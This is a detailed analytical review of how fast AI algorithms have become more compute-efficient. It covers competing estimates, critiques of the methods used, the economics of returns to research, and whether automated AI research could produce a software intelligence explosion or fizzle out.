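Catch-up is likely to be faster, for several reasons. Once a capable model exists, other labs can train smaller models on its outputs. They also know that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the first lab achieved it. And the first model to reach a new level is often inefficient, since a lab trying to set a record has little reason to save compute. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with perhaps a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to be explained by a week of progress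 in algorithms.

The same problem can produce absurdly high rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving happened every month, the annual rate would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, the estimated rate depends heavily on what is measured, even when the models and the benchmark are the same. Improvements shared across developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5. The smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) needed 50 times less compute than the first to do so. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold. If these two reductions took two years, they correspond to about 7-fold and 90-fold a year. These larger reductions also include whatever the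 most efficient developers did differently, as well as a good deal of luck and specialisation.

Distillation mainly helps labs catch up, so it is reasonable that Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models in 2025 and that Scher included them. The 2025 estimate of sixfold a year is still an imperfect measure of progress at the frontier, because it assumes that algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If that assumption is right, better algorithms alone would account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that the best models gained each year on the capability scale.

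Fast catch-up would be a problem for governments that want to regulate only the largest training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that eventually a dangerous model might need so little compute that nobody could monitor its training. If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP today and the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, training an equally good model in three years would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 24 years on four A100 GPUs. At Scher's overall guess of a factor of 20 a year, it would take about a month on the same GPUs.

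### Benchmarks and post-training

Labs train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than the abilities that users care about. Some test questions also end up in the training data. Both effects make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Scher's index also favours new models because it includes tests of using software tools, a skill that hardly any lab was training for in 2023. Old models score low on these tests, so a small new model can easily beat them.

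Rates also vary between score levels on a single benchmark, which an average over all scores doesn't show. In the price study by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching the lowest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell only 1.7-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold. Labs may have worked harder to make the most capable models cheaper, but prices also tend to fall quickly just after a new capability appears.

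Post-training is the largest gap in the data. The 2024 study of language models deliberately left it out. Later estimates include some of its benefits, since they use the scores of finished models, but labs rarely publish how much compute it takes. If researchers count the benefits but not the compute, they overstate progress. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his data, which would make the error small. The error could be larger for recent models such as Grok 4, which used a lot of post-training.

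Leaving out post-training, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Post-training was one of the main ways that models improved after 2023, and early reasoning models alone gained about a factor of ten on some benchmarks. This is a good argument for a total rate above 3 times a year, but not for any specific figure.

Reasoning models also look very efficient if one counts only training, because they shift some of the computing from training to use. The price study counts the extra tokens these models write, which is probably one reason it found a lower rate. It also found that about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond over time coincided with higher spending per benchmark run.

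### Whitfill's objection

The formula used in 2024 has a more basic problem. It assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms on any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill points out that some labs have better algorithms than others, and that labs choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

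If labs with better algorithms use less data because they can already beat their competitors without more, models trained on more data will do only slightly better than others from the same year, or no better at all. The fitted formula will then underestimate how much extra data helps and overestimate how much of the improvement over the years came from algorithms.

The bias can also go the other way. If the labs with the most data also have the best algorithms, the estimate will attribute gains from algorithms to data and understate algorithmic progress. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which direction is more common.

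The estimate may be too high. In the scaling law, the exponent β measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that vary the data but keep the algorithm the same give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress in using data equals the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes that rate nine times too high. If the same error applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be 76 months instead of 8.4, and algorithms would improve by only 12% a year.

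Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues thought the size of the models in their data explained the difference. Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and assuming a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of a lab's algorithms and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

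Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought that progress of several times a year was likely, because different methods support it, as do individual comparisons such as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. The second argument has some force. At 12% a year, algorithms would have become only 1.8 times as efficient between the two models, and it is hard to believe that GPT-3 with less than twice the compute would have matched gpt-oss-20b. But converting the difference in scores into a factor of compute still requires a curve fitted to other models, so the exact rate is open to the same kind of error.

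The 2025 estimate from Llama families also avoids part of the problem, because it measures the effect of compute among models that share the same algorithms. But it relies on very few models, all from one company.

Mertens and colleagues deal with the objection more directly. Their formula includes a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft got 60 times as much. After allowing for these differences, they still found shared progress of about 3.5 times a year, so differences between labs probably don't explain most of the measured progress.

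Differences in algorithm quality could still distort the number, because efficiency also varies a great deal among models from the same developer. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for release date, the most efficient tenth of the major developers' models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. The bias remains if a lab decides how long to train each model after seeing how well its methods work in small tests. Whitfill suggests that researchers could either run experiments in which they set the compute and the algorithm themselves, or look for cases where a lab's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithms.

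## The view that research spending buys better algorithms

The most straightforward explanation of these rates is that new algorithms come from research. More research brings faster progress, although each improvement takes more work than the last. Economists of innovation have a standard equation for this relationship, and applying it to AI gives results close to a threshold. Above that threshold, AI systems that did their own research could make progress faster and faster, while below it the acceleration would die away.

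### More effort, harder problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the view most fully in Forethought's 2025 report. They argue that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the argument to science as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human amount. They expect that once the two amounts are similar, a century's worth of technological progress will take less than ten years.

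Economists have good evidence from outside AI that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues split growth into two factors:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

They applied this to the whole American economy and to particular industries and companies. In many of these cases, the number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply. Computer chips are the best-known example. Moore's law held for decades, but doubling a chip's density eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, found considerable agreement about the data but less about how to interpret them.

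Chip research still had high returns. Over about 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of researchers produced roughly five doublings of density. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, or r. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for the price of computing. So r can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find.

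### The idea production function

The equation behind r is the idea production function, which goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Tadepalli writes it as

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- R is research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
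- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth from the same research falls by a factor of 2^β.
- δ (delta) is a constant that depends on the units.

To get from this equation to r takes three steps:

1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of efficiency is then δ × R^λ / A^β.
2. Suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate. The top and bottom of that fraction must then grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A.
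3. Rearrange to get r:

   r = λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

If research input grows at a steady rate, the total of all past research eventually grows at the same rate. So r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Growth rates give only r, the ratio of λ to β. An r of 1.5 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.67, or that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.33. If a lab suddenly had ten times as many researchers, for instance because AI systems started doing research, progress would at first be 10 times as fast if λ were 1, but only 3.2 times as fast if λ were 0.5.

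### Calculating r for AI

The growth rates in the formula are continuous, so a threefold rise in a year counts as ln 3, or 1.10. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and research input grows 2.1-fold, then

r = ln 3 / ln 2.1 = 1.10 / 0.74 = 1.5

Doubling all the research done so far would multiply efficiency by 2^1.5, or 2.8. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead, which is Anson Ho's guess, r rises to 3.1. The measure of research input makes just as much difference:

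| Research input | Growth per year | r if efficiency grows 3× a year | r if efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23× | 5.3 | 11 |
| Software researchers, inferred from a model | 2.1× | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| All staff at AI labs | 2.4× | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Lab staff and experiment compute combined | 3.2× | 0.95 | 2.0 |

All four input figures come from Tadepalli's survey of possible measures. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) chose the figure of 2.1-fold growth to make their model fit other trends, and nobody observed that growth directly. The 2.4-fold growth comes from an actual headcount, though it includes people who aren't researchers.

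Measuring research by spending gives nearly the same result as the last row. To turn spending into research input, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* subtracts growth in the price of researchers and computing from growth in spending. OpenAI's R&D budget grew 2.5-fold in 2025, and computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year. If about 60% of the budget went to computing and pay stayed the same, the budget bought about 3.2 times as much research input as the year before. Pay has risen, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

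Whether to count computing as research input depends on whether experiments limit progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well researchers and computing can replace each other, but got opposite results from their two models.

### Why the threshold is 1

While humans do the research, progress can continue whatever the value of r, because labs can hire more people. Efficiency keeps growing even if r is 0.5. The value of r becomes critical if AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

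In that case, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of efficiency in the equation is then proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. Each improvement then brings the next one sooner, producing a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

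Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the fizzle, and 1.5 times as many in the explosion:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
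| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both the fizzle and the explosion. In the explosion, however, the workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, while the work needed for the next doubling grows by only half, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The times add up to 8 months, at which point the model predicts infinite efficiency. The value of r is 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

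A real explosion would eventually stop, because even the best algorithms can do only so much with a fixed number of chips. As software approaches that limit, r must fall towards zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit is only slightly above the level at which AI can replace human researchers, but nobody has measured how far away it is.

Software progress could be dramatic even if it eventually fizzles out. Suppose the first doubling takes a month once AI does all the research. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year and then slow down. With an r of 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

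If each new generation of models takes months to train, that could delay the gains from better algorithms. Eth and Davidson reply that a lab can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, the lab could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have 10 times the effective compute. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one.

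The loop also depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run, whereas most estimates of r are based on how much compute researchers need to train one. The two usually fall together, because a lab that trains more efficiently can make a smaller model do the same job, but they may fall at different rates.

### Estimates from chess, vision and other software

Most published values of r go back to one project at Epoch AI, which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho describe in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For several kinds of software, they compared improvements in efficiency with a measure of research effort. The table adds a later estimate for language models, which Tadepalli lists:

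| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |

Chess has the best data, because research effort in most other fields is hard to track over short periods. It is also the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1. But chess programs have little in common with language models, and Eth and Davidson give the chess result less weight than the image recognition result.

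The estimate for image recognition, which is closer to current AI, uses the number of researchers in the field as the measure of effort, on the assumption that they are all equally productive. A later estimate by Epoch AI is 1.3, with a range of 0.7 to 2.1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought papers rely heavily on the same set of Epoch AI estimates, so these results are not independent.

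For language models, research effort was measured by the number of published papers on language processing. This count leaves out useful work from other parts of AI, such as Adam and residual connections, and any work that labs keep secret. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that if progress in a field comes partly from software progress elsewhere, a simple model will make an explosion look more likely than it is.

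Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. They advise readers to be especially cautious about this estimate, since most programmers don't work on new algorithms.

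They then adjusted the figures by judgement. Better post-training and faster answers, added to the gains from better training, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments, and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not. Each of these adjustments is about as large as the distance between most of the estimates and the threshold, so the final range depends at least as much on judgement as on the data.

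### The 2026 estimates

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli objects to any single value of r. The standard equation implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do.

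AI can then contribute more by becoming more efficient, so that the same chips get more work done on the tasks it can already do, and by becoming more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

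The returns for efficiency are just above the threshold:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Here 0.92 is the continuous growth rate equivalent to Tadepalli's 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency, and 0.86 is the continuous growth rate of research staff. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, Tadepalli started from the time horizon, a measure by the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. The calculation has four steps:

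1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.
3. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more training compute.
4. An assumption about how badly the remaining human tasks hold up the rest turns this into returns of 3.45.

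This result is imprecise, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It also depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research, although only 15 of the tasks used for the estimate took humans more than four hours.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli points out that this is not a 49% probability, because the ranges reflect the spread of published estimates. The simulation is more useful for showing which input matters. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. If Ho is right about a tenfold gain each year, and it applies to running models as well as training them, the returns for efficiency rise from 1.07 to about 2.7.

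*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, asks a different question. It looks for signs that a self-sustaining acceleration is already under way while humans still do much of the work. The condition is a product of three numbers:

r × (growth in research effort per unit of capability) × (growth in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

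Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they assume that both efficiency and research input triple each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and find that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

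The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

This conclusion is sensitive to r. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year and research input still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the reported gain. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

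### Does the spending cause the progress?

All these estimates divide one trend by another, which gives a number whether or not one causes the other. For instance, training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, so dividing ln 3 by ln 5 gives "returns to training compute" of 0.7. The calculation doesn't show whether the researchers or the larger training runs caused the algorithmic progress. If the training runs caused part of it, r is too high.

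Progress also attracts spending. ChatGPT's success is a large part of why AI labs have hired so many people since 2022. Labs pay for much of their research with investors' money, so their budgets depend on what investors expect AI to achieve. Suppose, as an extreme case, that algorithms would have become 3 times as efficient every year regardless of how many people worked on them, and that investors responded by paying for 2.4 times as many staff each year. An economist would calculate an r of 1.3, even though the extra staff had contributed nothing.

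People who hold the research view accept that success also attracts more research money. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. But if research spending and algorithmic progress each increase the other, the ratio of the two trends can't isolate the effect of research on algorithms.

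Reverse causation can also make r look too low. New researchers need time to produce results, and the formula holds only when growth is steady. Suppose the true r is 1.5, no work is duplicated, and the growth of labs' research suddenly rises from 1.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency would at first keep growing 1.8-fold a year, so an economist who measured r just after the change would get 0.7. The measured value would take a few years to return to 1.5. Something like this may have happened after 2022, when investment in AI labs rose sharply.

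Research clearly has some effect on algorithmic progress, since people had to think of attention and residual connections and then test them. It is uncertain how much more progress labs make when they double their research, and historical trends alone are poor evidence on that.

Changes in funding made for reasons unrelated to progress in AI would be better evidence. The National Science Foundation's grant cancellations in 2025 are one candidate, but universities do too little of the work on leading models for the effect to show up clearly.

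*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that labs could run the experiment themselves by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so a lab could instead vary the amount of AI labour rather than the number of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

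## The view that larger training runs explain most of the gains

On the scale view, a few scale-dependent innovations account for most of the measured progress in algorithms. An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, seems to grow with the size of the training run. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer, and labs had only trained larger and larger ones, anyone who compared each year's models with an old LSTM would still have measured rapid algorithmic progress. On this view, measured progress looks steady from year to year mainly because training compute has grown steadily.

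A group at the University of Chicago proposed an early version of the idea in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), which divided improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, a 2019 method that saves memory, is of the second kind. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only later. On a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements of the first kind together gave about a 3.5-fold gain, though one of them, FlashAttention, saves time but not arithmetic. The group estimated that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. But it ran its own tests at only one model size, so it relied on other papers to decide which improvements depended on scale.

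### Small changes to a small transformer

The main evidence for the scale view is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. After each swap, they retuned the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

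| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of layers | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent, which has no separate step size for each parameter | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
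| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the separate results suggest. A modern transformer differs from a 2017-style one in four of the components. Multiplying their individual gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 1.33-fold. Similarly, the full step from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplication.

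Gundlach and colleagues explain this with the example of a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run far worse than a Model T ever did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so anyone who judged the modern engine by that test would overrate it. Replacing one part of a modern transformer with an older one could exaggerate the modern part's value in the same way.

They couldn't easily test mixture-of-experts, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or better data at this scale, so they took rough figures from other research:

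7.9 × 2 (mixture-of-experts) × 3 (data) × 1.6 (tokenizers) = 76

That is about 290 times less than 22,000.

### A gain that grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs on the same collection of web text. The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million.

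For each family, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When both axes are logarithmic, each curve is a straight line whose steepness is α, so the transformer's line falls more steeply.

With parallel lines, one number is enough to describe the gain from a new algorithm. When the slopes differ, the gain has to be a function of compute, f(C). Gundlach and colleagues define it so that the new algorithm with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. For the LSTM and the transformer, it follows from the two exponents:

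1. An LSTM trained with compute C has a remaining loss (above 1.9) proportional to C^(−0.067).
2. To match it, the transformer needs compute C′ such that C′^(−0.093) falls in the same proportion. So C′ is proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72.
3. The gain is C / C′, which is proportional to C^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or 1.9. The transformer's compute grows more slowly, so a tenfold increase in it multiplies the gain by 2.4.

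The transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The difference between their exponents explains the increase. Between the two targets, the remaining loss falls from 3.4 to 2.5, which takes (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much compute, for the LSTM and (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much, for the transformer. The gain therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28. The small difference from 29 comes from rounding the exponents. Extending the lines to the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, implies a gain of about 77.

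The modern and 2017-style transformers had almost the same slope, 0.093 and 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. If the small difference in slope is real, the 1.33-fold gain would roughly double by the time training runs reached 10²² FLOP, but it would still be tiny compared with the gain from the change of architecture. AdamW and plain gradient descent also had nearly parallel lines, although plain gradient descent was less stable in training.

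### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

A lab can also improve its algorithms by dividing its compute differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing parameters and data together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Both recipes can use the same architecture, but if one reaches the same loss with less compute, switching to it counts as algorithmic progress.

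Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct, with these constants:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

They then worked out the loss of a lab that followed the Kaplan recipe, in which the number of parameters N grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens D only as C^0.27. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their formulas give:

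| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Predicted loss | 2.22 | 2.12 |

A lab using the Chinchilla recipe could reach a loss of 2.22 with only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the seemingly small difference of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency.

This gain also depends on scale. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recipes do almost equally well, and at 10²⁰ the gain is 1.2. It reaches 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴, because the Kaplan recipe leaves models increasingly short of data as they grow. Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments at scales where the recipes perform about equally well, so their mistake made little difference at the time and was hard to notice. Later researchers attributed it to Kaplan and colleagues' small models, their way of counting parameters, and their use of the same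 length of warm-up at the start of training for every model.

The calculation assumes that labs followed the Kaplan recipe, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows whether they did. GPT-3 did not follow it, even though Kaplan's team worked at OpenAI. For GPT-3's training compute, the Kaplan formulas give about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the loss formula above, GPT-3 needed about 3 times as much compute as a Chinchilla model of the same quality, whereas a model that followed the Kaplan recipe would have needed 11 times as much. The historical gain from the switch may therefore have been smaller than calculated.

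### Where the 88% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each innovation's share is its logarithm divided by the total:

| Source of gain | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan recipe | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
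| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and other changes that they treat as independent of scale | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total gain (72% and 16%), which works out to 2.1-fold progress a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times larger than this total. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could each explain part of the difference. The two innovations' share falls to just over 70% when measured against the full 22,000.

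These figures come from the latest version of the work. Earlier versions give very different totals, but the two innovations' share of the gains has hardly changed. In the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues give a total of 6,930 for the same years. The first version, which extended the lines to 2025, gave a total of over 20,000. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the work, reported that the two innovations made up 91% of the gains in that version.

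The share of progress that came from larger training runs is smaller than 88%, because a transformer beats an LSTM even at very small scale, and that part of the gain needed no extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 20-fold in all at 10¹⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, this is 37% of the 3,360-fold gain, which leaves 63% for the growth in compute.

The share of the gain attributed to larger training runs depends on the level at which compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses the first version's figures, compares a 21,400-fold gain along the historical path with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is about half the first. Larger training runs therefore account for between half and two thirds of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed,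 if their extrapolation is right. All of that contribution depended on the invention of the transformer.

Small developers have gained much less from better algorithms. The 20-fold improvement at 10¹⁶ FLOP took eleven years, and chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become about 45 times better over the same period. A university group that trains tiny models may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms, while a large lab has gained more from better algorithms.

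### How the rate depends on the reference

Scale-dependent innovations also make the rate of progress depend on which old algorithm serves as the reference. Suppose a lab trains mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design every year and increases the compute 4.1-fold each time, which is the historical trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. By their estimates, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. They assume that its advantage over a dense transformer is always a factor of 2. Starting from 2023, that gives:

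| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360× | 2× |
| 2024 | 5.3 × 10²² FLOP | 5,500× | 2× |
| 2025 | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 8,900× | 2× |
| 2026 | 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 14,600× | 2× |

The algorithm never changes in this example. Someone who used the LSTM as the reference would report 63% progress a year, and someone who used the dense transformer would report none. Both measurements would be correct, but the lab could use only the second to judge whether its algorithms are better than last year's.

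*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a similar example to argue that Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months is mostly an artefact of their method. One commenter doubted this because the 2024 data include models of different sizes from the same year and models of similar size from different years. In principle, that should let a statistical model separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs.

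Later models also tended to use more training compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of time precisely. The formula also had no term for a new algorithm making the scaling curve steeper, so any such effect was counted as progress over time. Anson Ho has since accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter that much of the measured gain could come from scaling up a handful of innovations.

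### Davidson's reply

If progress depends on larger training runs, it should slow down when compute stops growing. That matters for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen on a fixed number of chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that scale-dependent algorithms make such an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is probably small. He argues that AI companies probably compare each new model with their own recent algorithms. Training compute grows only a few-fold between such comparisons, so this growth can't inflate the measured gains very much.

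Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. It could measure the improvement in two ways:

1. It finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.
2. It trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one, so the gain is 2.5.

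The second calculation is the right one if compute stays fixed. In this example, the first overstates the gain by a third. By contrast, a comparison with the LSTM includes the effect of many years of growth in compute.

The fitted slopes suggest that Davidson's example may exaggerate the problem. If each year's algorithms differed from the previous year's in the way that the modern transformer differs from the 2017-style one, tripling the compute would inflate the gain by only about 5%. Inflating it by half would require a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers, and such changes are rare.

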